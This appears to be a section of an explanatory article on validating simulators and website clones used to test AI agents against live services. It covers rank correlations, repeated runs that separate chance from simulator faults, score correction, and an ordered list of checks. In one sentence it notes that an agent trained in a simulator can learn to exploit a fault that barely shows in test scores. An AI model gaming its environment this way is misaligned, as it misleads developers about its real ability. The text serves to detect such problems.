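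These correlations are across types of task, such as finding a product or looking up the returns policy, not across agents. With seven types of task, a Spearman correlation of 0.964 means that the live and twin rankings differ only in the order of two neighbouring types. This is good evidence that tasks which are hard in the live shops are also hard in the twins, but it doesn't show that the twins would rank a set of agents correctly. Filtering products and looking up policies were easier in the twins, so a test with many such tasks would overstate how well agents do in the live shops. Savadikar and colleagues accept that the twins don't completely replace live testing.

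*WebHarbor* compared four agents on cloned and live sites, and they ranked in the same order on both. This is encouraging, because a random order would match only one time in 24. A similar test on tasks that send messages, change bookings or spend money would be more useful, and could use test accounts on real services.

### Separating chance from a faulty simulator

In an example in the first section, an agent completed 60 of 100 tasks in both settings, but the results differed on 30 tasks, some of them by chance. Running the agent twice in each setting shows how many. Suppose that its two live runs differ on 18 tasks and its two simulated runs differ on 16. Chance then accounts for about 17 differences, the average of the two. The other 13 point to a difference between the settings. If p_s and p_r are the agent's true chances of completing a task in simulation and in reality, the expected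 excess is exactly

average over tasks of (p_s − p_r)²

An excess of 13 in 100 tasks therefore means a typical difference of about 36 percentage points per task, even though the overall gap is zero. If the repeated runs had also differed on 30 tasks, there would be no sign of a faulty simulator. With only 100 tasks, each of these counts can be off by several, so a small excess is weak evidence of a fault.

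The tasks that account for the excess are the ones to investigate. If most of them involve attachments, for example, the developer can start by comparing recorded replies for attachments.

Paired runs can also turn a simulated score into an estimate of the live one. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SureSim, a robotics method that combines many simulated runs with a few paired real ones. A simple version is to run the agent on many tasks in simulation, take its average score, and add the average live score minus the average simulated score on the paired tasks.

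This helps only if the simulator predicts individual results well. In the first section's main example, the agent completed 25 tasks only in simulation and 5 only in reality. The correction then has a standard error of 5.1 points, slightly more than the 5.0 from using the live results alone, so even a million simulated runs wouldn't make the estimate more precise. If the agent had completed 20 tasks only in simulation and none only in reality, the standard error would fall to 4.0 points. SureSim also found that adding simulated runs didn't make the estimate more precise when simulated and real results were weakly correlated.

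### In what order should a developer run the checks?

It makes sense to start with the cheap checks, because a paired test of a simulator with obvious bugs wastes live runs. Each check also misses something:

| Order | Check | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare each tool with its own description (contract checking) | A description that doesn't match the live service |
| 2 | List what the simulator omits or simplifies | Differences that nobody has noticed |
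| 3 | Compare replies with recorded traffic | Faults in requests that nobody recorded, or wrong values in a reply with the right structure |
| 4 | Send altered requests to the live service (the differential probe) | Mistakes that nobody thought to try, or effects of writes that are unsafe to test |
| 5 | Replay recorded calls from the same starting data | Unrealistic starting data, or errors that build up when the agent takes a new path |
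| 6 | Score several agents on the same tasks in both settings, with repeated runs | The cause of a gap, differences smaller than the margin of error, or problems in tasks that are unsafe to run live |
| 7 | Give the agent a small share of real work under supervision | Rare failures |

A developer who only wants to compare two versions of an agent may not need to eliminate the average gap, as long as the simulator ranks agents correctly. Someone who will train an agent in the simulator should put more effort into the third, fourth and fifth checks, because the agent can learn to exploit a fault that hardly affects a test score. Developers usually check the training itself by testing the trained agent on live software, as in the experiments with replicas of websites.

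Paired scores can also miss differences in conduct, so reviewers should compare the recorded actions as well as the grades.

The last check is a limited release, which *Agentic Behavior Engineering* calls a production canary, to test whether an improvement in simulation is real. It is necessary because a simulator and its grader can share a wrong assumption. If one developer writes both and believes that refunds are always immediate, the simulator will confirm every refund at once and the grader will accept it, so the error will show up only with a real refund.

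All of these results go out of date when the service changes. Li and colleagues recorded or refreshed their replies between 19 and 27 March 2026, within two weeks of testing their agents. A single command repeats the capture and the comparison. A developer could run such a command every week and after each announced update, and repeat the paired test on a small set of tasks when the replies change. If the developer then repairs the simulator, they also have to retest the older agents. Otherwise, a new agent may seem better only because the simulator has changed.
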